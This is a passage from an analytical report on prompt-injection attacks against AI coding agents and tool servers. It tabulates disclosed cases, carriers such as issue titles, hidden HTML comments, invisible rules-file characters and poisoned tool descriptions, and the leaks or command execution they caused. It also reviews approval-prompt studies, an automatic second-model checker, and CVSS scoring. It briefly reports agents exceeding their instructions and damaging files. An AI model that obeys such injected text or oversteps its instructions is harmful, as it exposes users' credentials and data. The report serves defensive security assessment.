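The public evidence on poisoned descriptions consists of demonstrations, benchmarks and scans, with no confirmed case of a poisoned description harming a real user. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found no descriptions containing overt instructions to the model, such as orders to hide an action from the user.

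That result is weaker evidence than the number of servers suggests. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it examined, and it looked for wording like that in published demonstrations, so it would miss a disguised instruction. A remote server may also send descriptions that differ from those in its published code. Even so, crude poisoning is probably uncommon in the registry.

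Attackers have published malicious tool servers, but the known ones contained ordinary malicious code. The first that researchers reported was postmark-mcp, an npm package that imitated a genuine tool for sending e-mail. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), its developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and two days later released a version that stole users' e-mails. JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* describes three packages on the main public registry for Python software that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer through what JFrog calls "straightforward malicious code".

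Attackers probably prefer code to poisoned descriptions because code is more reliable. A tool server that runs on the user's computer already has the user's permissions, so its author gains little by instructing a model to steal a file that the server could read directly. A poisoned description is more useful to someone who runs a remote server, whose code can reach the user's files or other accounts only through the agent.

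## What the victim had to do in each case

A poisoned tool description works only if the victim connects the server, but a stranger's issue can reach an agent in a pipeline without any action by the victim. The table rates 18 of the disclosed cases on the four-level scale of victim actions, starting with those that required none. If a chain needed several actions, the table gives the highest level. It leaves out choices that did not involve the attacker's item, such as installing a workflow. "Demonstrated" means researchers carried out the attack in a test.

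| Case | Carrier | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | Victim's action | Could a person see the instructions? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Issue title | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | None | Yes | Occurred |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | None | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | None | Yes | Demonstrated |
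| GitInject | Rules file in a pull request | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | None | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Gemini CLI, unattended | Settings file in a pull request | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | None | Yes, in the file | Described by Google |
| GitHub MCP server | Issue | Anyone with an account | Repository owner's | Ordinary request, plus approvals by default | Yes | Demonstrated |
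| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Slack message | Anyone who can post in the channel | Developer's | Ordinary request | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Claude Desktop extensions | Web page in search results | Page's owner | User's | Ordinary request | Not reliably | Partly demonstrated |
| Copilot, Khan's attack | Issue | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | Choosing: assigning the issue | No, the text changed afterwards | Demonstrated |
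| Copilot, Comment and Control | Issue | Anyone with an account | Maintainers' | Choosing: assigning the issue | No, HTML comment | Demonstrated |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 | Settings file | Whoever controls the repository | Visitors' | Choosing: opening the repository | Yes, in the file | Demonstrated |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Source file or README | Whoever controls the repository | Visitors' | Choosing: opening the project | Yes | Demonstrated |
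| Rules File Backdoor | Rules file | Anyone who shares one | Developers' | Choosing: adopting the file | No, invisible characters | Demonstrated |
| Antigravity guide | Web page | Page's owner | Developer's | Choosing: supplying the link | Barely, one-point type | Demonstrated |
| Claude Code hooks | Settings file | Whoever controls the repository | Visitors' | Approving: the trust prompt | Yes, in the file | Demonstrated |
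| Gemini CLI README | README | Project's maintainers | Visitors' | Approving: a harmless search | Yes, inside a long license | Demonstrated |
| Tool poisoning in Cursor | Tool description | Whoever runs the server | Connected users' | Approving: a call that looked like addition | Not in the normal display | Demonstrated |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Settings file | Anyone with write access to the project | Teammates' | Approving: a harmless entry, earlier | Only by rereading the file | Demonstrated |

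Victims generally had to do less when the attacker could write somewhere the victims already worked, such as their issue tracker or a Slack channel. An attacker who relied on a separate repository, web page or tool server usually had to attract the victim to it first. The search result in the Claude Desktop case is an exception, because the agent found the page itself.

Each row lists the carrier that the researchers used or described, but attackers can exploit some flaws through several carriers. Cyata names a README, an issue and a web page as possible carriers for its attack on Anthropic's Git server, so this case has no single place on the scale.

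### How the agent starts

Issues appear at three levels of the scale. The attacker did much the same thing each time, writing an issue on a public project, but the agent started in different ways. Cline's workflow passed new issues to an agent automatically, the owner in the GitHub MCP case asked the agent about the open issues, and Copilot started only after a maintainer assigned it an issue.

With settings files, what the victim had to do also varied within one product. Before the fix recorded in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI asked interactive users to trust a folder but trusted it automatically in unattended runs, so the same file could require the victim to choose to trust the folder or to do nothing.

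*CONTRA* (2026), a study of risky ways to configure personal agents, found that agents were more likely to take harmful actions when started on a timer than when a user was interacting with them directly. These timer-started agents rarely asked the user for confirmation. The study did not test injected instructions, but an agent that rarely asks for confirmation gives the user less chance to stop an attack.

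In all eight coding agents that Lee and colleagues examined, tool descriptions reached the model without the user doing anything or being notified. File names in a folder, which can also carry an injection, reached the model this way in three of the agents, while the other five required a further step from the user.

How much the victim has to do can depend on their settings, even within one product. Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call, as Invariant Labs acknowledged. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) write in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that the victim of the GitHub MCP attack never sees a confirmation prompt, but that is true only if the user has relaxed this default.

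### Choices made before the attack

In all five cases that required no action from the victim, someone had already set up a pipeline that ran an agent on strangers' contributions. Aonan Guan told SecurityWeek that the same pattern probably extends to agents that process Slack messages, e-mail or Jira tickets. The decision that matters is whether to connect such an agent to an inbox, and someone usually makes it before any attacker has written there.

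A maintainer who installs a workflow has nothing dangerous to inspect yet, unlike someone who opens a dangerous file. The maintainer can judge only how much damage a stranger could later do with the workflow. Someone who connects a malicious tool server at least has a chance to refuse it.

Permission settings are another choice users make before an attack. Invariant Labs stated that many users choose "Always Allow" but gave no figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for a different product, Claude Code. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. About 62% of users had either run Claude Code with prompts turned off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and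 a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

For these users, many attacks that normally require an approval require only an ordinary request. A disclosure that describes the default settings can therefore overstate how much a typical victim has to do for the attack to work.

### Routine requests and suspicious attachments

Most employees can do their jobs while following their company's advice not to open unexpected attachments from strangers. A maintainer cannot, because reading unexpected reports from strangers is part of the job. A maintainer who asks an agent to go through the open issues also exposes it to whatever anyone has posted, whereas someone who opens an attachment has chosen that particular file.

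Requests about unfamiliar code can be just as ordinary. CyberScoop reports that in Tracebit's demonstration, the researcher asked Gemini CLI to "have a look at the codebase here". A cautious programmer might make that request because the code is unfamiliar.

Visible instructions help only if someone reads them before the agent does. All five attacks that needed no action from the victim used text a person could have read, but nobody had to read it before the agent did. In four of the six cases where the victim chose the attacker's item, the researchers concealed the text or changed it after the victim's decision. Concealment seems most useful to an attacker when the victim has a reason to look. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise developers to inspect a project's configuration folders before opening the project. This inspection would reveal a hostile settings file, but developers would need to know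 what every tool's settings can do.

### Whether approval prompts stop attacks

Four cases in the table required the victim to accept a prompt, and none of the prompts showed the harmful action. Cursor's prompt to confirm an addition, for example, left out the stolen key. Even a victim who read carefully would not have found the attack in most of these prompts.

Approval prompts in current products are often uninformative even without an attacker. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. For instance, a request to run a setup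 script does not show what the script contains.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 article. These rates do not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language and appear less often.

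In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that testers refused. Neither the testers nor the check stopped the remaining 110.

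The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose passwords were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with its automatic check. Even so, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. An injected action disguised as part of the task could be harder to notice.

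Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey in which 107 others answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

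Over three quarters of the survey's respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. But many of the attacks in the table begin with reading. The GitHub MCP attack read private repositories before it published anything, and Gemini CLI asked to search a README. Most respondents also said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but a request to read a file may not show that the file contains any.

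Fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Others set their own rules in advance. Although they saw only 10.9 prompts on average, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They mostly chose rules that told the agent to ask, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

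Yan's participants seem much more careful than Anthropic's testers, but the experiments differed too much to compare directly. Yan described each action in plain language, and the whole session had fewer prompts than many coding sessions. Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight. The agent did not receive injected instructions in either experiment.

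Warnings elsewhere on the screen may be even less effective. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through AI agents, only 24% of users noticed the initial security disclaimer, although about 75% felt sure they could spot problems with AI.

### The vendors' case for prompts and for their replacements

Permission prompts stop some attacks, and they let a user refuse an action that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls asking before every file change and shell command "a safe default", but the user cannot start a long task and leave. This leads people to turn prompts off, so a strict default may protect a typical user less than a milder one that they leave on.

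A sandbox limits the damage even if the user pays no attention. Google made this argument in its response to Tracebit's report. Anthropic also considers sandboxing safe, but says that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring the network or the host computer break the isolation. A sandbox around the local machine would not have stopped the GitHub MCP leak, because the agent moved the data through its authorized connection to GitHub.

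Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, uses a second model to check actions before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages, files or other tool results the agent has read, so injected text in them cannot reach it directly. A separate scan of incoming content warns the agent about apparent injections. The second model does not check edits inside the project because the user can review them afterwards, so developers are responsible for checking the code the agent writes.

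In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems. It later compared auto mode with how people actually behave, and auto mode did well by that standard. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. Many users on those plans will therefore see fewer approval prompts, and the last level of the scale will apply to them less often.

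The evidence on injection specifically is harder to interpret. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several models. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test. The benefit of an automatic reviewer was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, so the test is an imperfect comparison of the two companies.

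If automatic checks block three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so the program stops.

### Exploitability and frequency

A chain that requires nothing from the victim is easier to exploit, but attacks that use it may still be rare. Hidden attacks were rare in Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub, even though anyone can open an issue on most public projects. OffSeq Radar, which tracks vulnerabilities, listed no known real-world use of Comment and Control in its entry on SecurityWeek's report. On 5 November 2026, OffSeq Radar's entry on the research by Donenfeld and Vanunu still described CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited. Of the cases in the table, only the Cline attack is publicly known to have reached real users.

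These records probably miss some attacks, because a stolen credential may leave no obvious trace on the victim's machine. But they are not evidence that the easiest attacks are the most common. Attackers also need a worthwhile target and a model that follows their instructions.

Success rates in experiments do not measure how often attacks occur, and rates from different studies do not show how the carriers rank. README instructions succeeded far more often in Day and colleagues' tests than web page injections did in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, but this does not show that web pages are safer. The studies used different models, and success meant running a script in the first but could mean replying in German in the second.

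Rates can vary just as widely within one study. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the rate depended heavily on what the user asked for, even though the projects and the model stayed the same. Maloyan and Namiot report rates of 41% to 84% for the AIShellJack attacks through rules files, depending on the attacker's goal. They collected these figures from many studies without repeating the experiments, so their survey shows how much results differ but cannot adjust for the reasons.

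A fair comparison has to change only the carrier, as Isbarov and colleagues did in their paired tests of rules files and pull request text. Nobody has yet published such tests for all the carriers in the table.

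## How the victim's action changes severity scores

CVSS has no field for the carrier and only one for the victim's action, User Interaction. Its two or three values, depending on the CVSS version, have to cover everything from making a routine request to accepting a warning. The choice of value can change a score by a full point, and scorers often choose different values for very similar attacks.

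### The arithmetic in version 3.1

A version 3.1 base score adds an exploitability part, for how easy the attack is, to an impact part, for how much harm it does. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines the first part as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

| Field | Weights |
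|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

Attack Complexity covers conditions outside the attacker's control, and Privileges Required covers the access an attacker needs beforehand.

Suppose an attack has low complexity, needs no privileges, and does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each "high" has a weight of 0.56, so the impact subscore is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. If the attacker can act over a network without a user's involvement, the exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to take part, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. If the Attack Vector is also Local, the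 score is 7.8.

Another field, Scope, records whether the attack harms something outside the vulnerable component's own security boundary, such as when a program escapes from a sandbox. In this example, a changed scope raises the impact part to 6.05. The formula then multiplies the total by 1.08 and caps the result at 10.

| Attack Vector and User Interaction | Exploitability | Score, scope unchanged | Score, scope changed |
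|---|---|---|---|
| Network, None | 3.89 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Network, Required | 2.84 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Local, Required | 1.83 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Google's April 2026 advisory for Gemini CLI, which OSV reproduces, has the combination of metrics that gives a score of 10.0. The same flaw would score 9.6 if it required a user to act. The drop looks small only because scores are capped at 10.0. Without the cap, the first score would be 10.8.

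FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Requiring the user to act therefore lowers the example from critical to high if the scope is unchanged, but leaves it critical if the scope has changed.

To set the weights, FIRST's working group sorted combinations of values into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those levels. It accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the intended level. Because the weights do not come from data on how people behave, the 0.62 is not an estimate of how many users would cooperate with an attacker.

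### Files that a user is tricked into opening

The Local value also covers a remote attacker who tricks a user into opening a malicious document. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) extends this to malicious content that a user downloads or receives. If the flaw does not depend on a network, the value should normally be Local, whether the file came from a website or a USB drive.

This rule counts the victim's action twice. Because the attacker relies on a user, Attack Vector is Local and User Interaction is Required. Together, the two values lower the example's score from 9.8 to 7.8.

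A cloned repository fits the rule well, since its README, rules files and settings files would have the same effect if they arrived on a USB drive. An issue or a web page is harder to classify because the agent fetches it over the network, often without the user choosing it, but the same text might work just as well in a local file.

FIRST's rule suits a document reader, which opens the file a user gives it. A coding agent can take in files, web pages and chat messages, so the same flaw may seem to be Local with one carrier and Network with another. FIRST asks scorers to assume a reasonable worst case, which favors Network if the agent can fetch the attacker's text itself. Local fits better if the victim has to bring the attacker's files to the computer.

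Before coding agents existed, scorers already disagreed about whether the attack vector for a malicious file should be Local or Network. The security company Tripwire complained that FIRST's guidance for CVSS version 3 contradicted itself. The user guide called for Local, but an updated example listed a malicious PDF as Network because the victim could load it locally or over a network. Tripwire wanted to reserve Network for true network vulnerabilities.

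### None, Passive or Active

In version 3.1, Required also covers a process that a user started. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) gives examples of version 4.0's Passive and Active values that help classify the victims' actions in the published cases.

| What the victim does | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because a new issue starts the agent | None | None |
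| Asks the agent to summarize the open issues | Required | Passive |
| Opens the attacker's repository with an agent | Required | Passive, arguably Active |
| Approves a prompt | Required | Active |

Asking an agent to summarize open issues resembles FIRST's example of using a website that an attacker has altered. In both cases, the person does something normal and encounters the attacker's content without choosing to.

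Opening a repository falls between running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the computer, which is Passive, and importing a file in a specific way, which is Active. Passive seems the better fit if the user does not override any protection. However, opening a stranger's repository then gets the same value as asking about one's own issue tracker, although the user has a much better chance of avoiding the attack when opening the repository.

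FIRST lists accepting a prompt as Active, regardless of what the prompt shows. The Cursor user who approved a call to add numbers, unaware that it also contained a private key, would count the same as someone who dismissed a clear warning.

A choice the victim made before the attack is better treated as part of the configuration than as user interaction. Someone who selected "Always Allow" weeks earlier, for example, was not interacting with the attacker's content. FIRST tells scorers to assume any reasonable configuration the attack needs. An attack on a workflow that runs an agent on every new issue therefore requires no user interaction, even though a maintainer installed the workflow.

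The user guide calls a configuration unreasonable if it deliberately disables security features or goes against the vendor's documented guidance. Turning off all approval prompts could qualify, although vendors offer the setting and many people use it. A scorer could also argue that Anthropic's advice to run Claude Code Security Review only on trusted pull requests excludes the setup that Aonan Guan attacked. If that argument were accepted, a vendor could lower a score by adding a warning to its documentation, without making the product safer.

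### Published vectors

A vector is the list of values used to calculate a score. The table covers disclosed cases with public vectors, plus CVE-2025-54130, a closely related Cursor flaw. GitHub issued the CVEs for Cursor, Claude Code and Anthropic's Git server. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often adds its own score.

| Flaw | Scorer and CVSS version | Attack Vector | Complexity | Privileges | User Interaction | Score |
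|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, advisory of April 2026 | Google, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | None | 10.0 |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | Google, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | None | 10.0 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | GitHub, 3.1 | Network | High | Low | None | 8.5 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | None | 9.8 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54130 | GitHub, 3.1 | Network | High | Low | None | 7.5 |
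| Cursor, CVE-2025-54130 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | None | 9.8 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Original record, 3.1 | Network | Low | High | None | 7.2 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | Low | None | 8.8 |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft, 3.1 | Local | Low | None | Required | 7.8 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | GitHub, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | Passive | 8.7 |
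| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | Required | 8.8 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | GitHub, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | Passive | 5.3 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | None | 7.5 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68143 | GitHub, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | Passive | 6.5 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68143 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | Required | 8.8 |
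| Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | GitHub, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | Passive | 6.3 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | NVD, 3.1 | Network | Low | None | Required | 7.1 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68145 | GitHub, 4.0 | Network | Low | None | Passive | 6.4 |

Version 4.0 calculates scores differently, so a gap between a 3.1 score and a 4.0 score need not mean that the scorers disagreed.

Different attacks can also get the same score. NVD gave 8.8 to CVE-2025-59536, which a stranger can exploit only if a user opens a repository. It also gave 8.8 to the flaw that Charikov and colleagues reported, which an attacker with some access to the project can supposedly exploit without any user action. The scores match because the scoring formula gives low privileges and required user interaction the same weight, 0.62.

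### Cursor and Copilot

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54135 (GCVE-0-2025-54135)* (2025) lists both scores for CVE-2025-54135, in which a Slack message led Cursor's agent to change a settings file. GitHub chose high complexity, low privileges and a changed scope, while NVD chose low complexity, no privileges and an unchanged scope. GitHub's original record, held by MITRE, gives a score of 8.6, but the formula produces 8.5 for its vector, and NVD lists GitHub's score as 8.5.

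Neither scorer counted user interaction. The official description says Cursor could write the file "without user approval", and the scorers may have treated the lack of approval as a lack of interaction. But the message presumably reached the agent because the developer had asked for something that involved Slack. FIRST counts starting a process as user interaction, so Required fits better.

GitHub's choice of low privileges is also doubtful. FIRST bases this metric on the privileges an attacker needs on the vulnerable system, which here is Cursor, so an account the attacker may need to post in the Slack channel doesn't count. If the attack requires user interaction but no privileges, and NVD's other values are kept, the score would be 8.8. That is close to GitHub's figure, though it comes from different metric values.

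FIRST's guidance on chained vulnerabilities is consistent with this. In its example, a remote attacker uses one flaw, which requires a user's help, to run code with limited effect, then uses a second flaw to do much greater harm. FIRST combines the easier access of the first flaw with the greater impact of the second, which produces the vector that scores 8.8.

CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot and CVE-2025-54130 in Cursor both let injected text change an editor's settings file and then run commands. Microsoft's vector gives the Copilot flaw a score of 7.8, according to the record held by MITRE. NVD gave the Cursor flaw 9.8, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), while GitHub gave it 7.5, according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-54130* (2025).

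Microsoft's vector and NVD's differ only in Attack Vector and User Interaction, which account for the whole two-point gap. The victims' actions do not justify the gap, because both agents could receive the injected text through several carriers, and in both cases the user normally had to ask for something first. A company that fixes critical flaws before high ones would patch Cursor first, mainly because the two scorers interpreted the rules differently.

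### Claude Code and the Git server

NVD also scored the same victim action inconsistently. CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 both took effect when the victim opened the attacker's repository in Claude Code, before the victim could answer the trust prompt. NVD marked user interaction as Required for the first (GCVE, 2025) but None for the second (GCVE, 2026). Marking it as Required for the second would have lowered that score from 7.5 to 6.5 and the severity label from high to medium.

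Scoring User Interaction as Required would match how NVD has corrected other scorers. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares its scores with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. NVD changed a score of None to Required because it had identified browsing, link clicking or file interaction, and opening a stranger's repository is surely a file interaction.

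GitHub chose Passive user interaction for both Claude Code flaws, but its 5.3 score for CVE-2026-21852 assumes low harm in all three impact categories. NVD chose high harm to confidentiality because the attack exposed the user's API key. A leaked administrator password is also rated as high harm to confidentiality in an example in FIRST's user guide, which scores 7.5. GitHub's interaction value and NVD's impact value both seem right, so neither published score is fully convincing.

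For Anthropic's Git server, the scorers agree that a user has to take part but disagree about which system is harmed. Intruder lists CVE-2025-68143 at 6.5 under version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3.1. GitHub's 4.0 vector puts all the harm on other systems and none on the tool server. CVE-2025-59536 has the same exploitability values and the same high harm, but on the vulnerable system itself, and scores 8.7. Moving the harm to the vulnerable system therefore raises the score by 2.2 points, a larger change than requiring a user makes in the version 3.1 example. Intruder also lists CVE-2025-68144 lower under version 4.0 (6.3) than under version 3.1 (7.1).

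Scorers do not always choose Active, even where FIRST's wording clearly calls for it. In another Cursor flaw, fixed in version 1.3, the user clicked a malicious link to install a tool server and accepted an installation prompt that left out part of the command. GitHub's vector, displayed by NVD, nevertheless lists user interaction as Passive, with a score of 5.3. It also lists the harm to confidentiality as only low, although the flaw could run the attacker's command on the user's computer.

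### Gemini CLI in a pipeline

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) shows that Google gave the settings-file flaw in Gemini CLI a CVSS 4.0 score of 10.0 and rated it as requiring no user interaction. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a CVSS 3 score of 7.8. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* gives both scores in one entry and labels the flaw "important" and "critical".

The lower score uses a Local attack vector and no required privileges. With high harm and an unchanged scope, those values give 7.8 if user interaction is Required and 8.4 if it is None, so the scorer probably chose Required. Google's choice of None fits the flaw better, because the flaw affects unattended runs, in which a stranger's pull request can bring the malicious file to the agent without anyone opening it. Required would follow FIRST's rule if someone had to open the file.

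### A model that complies only sometimes

CVSS 3.1 has no field for how often a model follows injected instructions. The closest field is Attack Complexity, which is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

Changing attack complexity to High lowers the 9.8 example to 8.1, a bigger drop than requiring user interaction causes. A model that follows injected instructions only some of the time might justify a High rating, but attacks that succeed 1% of the time and 60% of the time would then get the same rating. GitHub rated complexity High for CVE-2025-54135, but the record doesn't explain why. The rating could reflect the model's unreliability, or the fact that the attack worked only if the settings file did not already exist.

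CVSS 4.0 has a more suitable field, Attack Requirements, which is set to Present if an attack depends on conditions the attacker does not fully control and may need several attempts. FIRST gives the example of a race condition, in which the attacker has to act at the right moment. A model that does not reliably follow injected instructions creates a similar problem.

All six version 4.0 vectors in the table have None in this field. That value is correct for the settings-file flaws, because the program acts without the model. It is questionable for the three Git server flaws, where an injection works only if the model follows the attacker's text and writes a harmful tool call.

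A low success rate also limits an attacker less when the attacker can retry without waiting for the victim to act. Suppose an injection works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can start an agent by opening issues would have about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If each attempt needs a user's request, and the user makes only one, the chance stays at 5%. CVSS 3.1 scores attack complexity and user interaction separately and multiplies the two values, so it does not capture this difference.

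A score can also become outdated without any change to the product's code, because an agent may become easier or harder to mislead when its vendor changes the model. FIRST, however, describes base values as constant over time.

### Permissions and local conditions

A base score reflects the reasonable worst case across all installations. It is the same whether an agent has a read-only token or can publish software, although the same injected issue could do far more damage in the second case.

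CVSS lets an organization replace a flaw's base values with environmental values that match its own setup. For example, a company whose pipeline opens repositories automatically could change the user interaction value from Required to None, which could raise a score of 8.8 to 9.8. A company that gives its agents few permissions could lower the impact values. FIRST recommends such adjustments and warns against using the base score alone to judge risk, but vendors usually publish only the base score.

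The values that version 3.1 calls temporal cover facts that change after disclosure. Microsoft's vector for CVE-2025-53773 lists the exploit as unproven and an official fix as available, which together reduce the score from 7.8 to 6.8. Two groups of researchers had demonstrated the attack in August 2025, but the record still listed the exploit as unproven after an update in February 2026. Changing that value to "proof of concept" would raise the adjusted score to 7.0 and its label from medium to high.

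Severity is also separate from the likelihood of an attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to the GCVE records, the estimate was about 25% for CVE-2025-59536 in late October 2026 and about 0.03% for CVE-2026-21852 in May. The dates differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap would be hard to predict from the NVD scores of 8.8 and 7.5.

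### Findings without a CVE

Although a flaw can receive a CVSS score without a CVE, security teams usually find scores through CVE databases. Anthropic rated Guan's Comment and Control report 9.4, but none of the three affected companies had issued a CVE when the research was published.

GitHub classified its part of the report as a known architectural limitation, according to SecurityWeek, a category that does not easily fit a system designed to rate individual vulnerabilities. Guan told the outlet that the injection "is not a bug", because the agent is supposed to process the text that carries it. GitHub's classification may describe the cause accurately, but the attack still exposed four credentials, and a user deciding whether to enable Copilot needs to know that.

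CVSS could still describe the three attacks. User Interaction would be None for Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action. For Copilot, Passive seems reasonable under version 4.0 because assigning an issue is a normal use of the product and does not override a protection, although the maintainer does choose the attacker's issue.

User Interaction also limits some findings' scores. LayerX's attack on Claude Desktop extensions began with a calendar event but took effect only after the user asked Claude to take care of things. That request sets User Interaction to Required, which limits the version 3.1 base score to 9.6. A score of 10.0 would be justified only if Claude processed the calendar without a request.

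Even when a vendor issues a CVE, it may arrive late. Google published its Gemini CLI advisory on 24 April 2026. Three days later, Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) listed the flaw with no CVE. Google published CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026).

The CVE's description also covers only the malicious settings file and omits the ignored tool limits, the half of the advisory that involved prompt injection. A team that relied on CVEs would have waited two months and then learned about only one of the two problems.

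### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a security non-profit, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ways an agent could make a weakness more harmful. The scorer rates ten such factors and combines them into an agentic risk score. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations.

This addresses a gap, since a weakness is more serious in an agent that can run commands than in a program that only displays text. OWASP also scores ten broad kinds of risk, such as tool misuse and the manipulation of an agent's goals, so it can cover an architectural problem that has no CVE. Its examples of tool misuse include hidden instructions in a tool's description, the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in Cursor.

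AIVSS is less helpful for scoring the victim's action. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score, so any mistake in the User Interaction field carries over. If GitHub had marked the Cursor installation flaw as Active, the AIVSS calculation would have started from a different baseline, but scorers cannot use AIVSS to determine which baseline is right.

OWASP lists a separate risk for systems that have no way to pause an agent and ask a person for verification. This is sensible, but a confirmation prompt offers little protection if it hides the harmful action. A scorer who gave full credit for having a prompt would underestimate the severity of attacks like the one on Cursor's addition tool.

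A further objection is that ratings such as low, medium and high rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so adding or multiplying them can make a judgment look more precise than it is. OWASP acknowledges this in a caveat about ordinal and interval scales, and CVSS has the same weakness. AIVSS adds ten more ratings, and scorers who disagree about a field with only two or three values may well disagree about those too.
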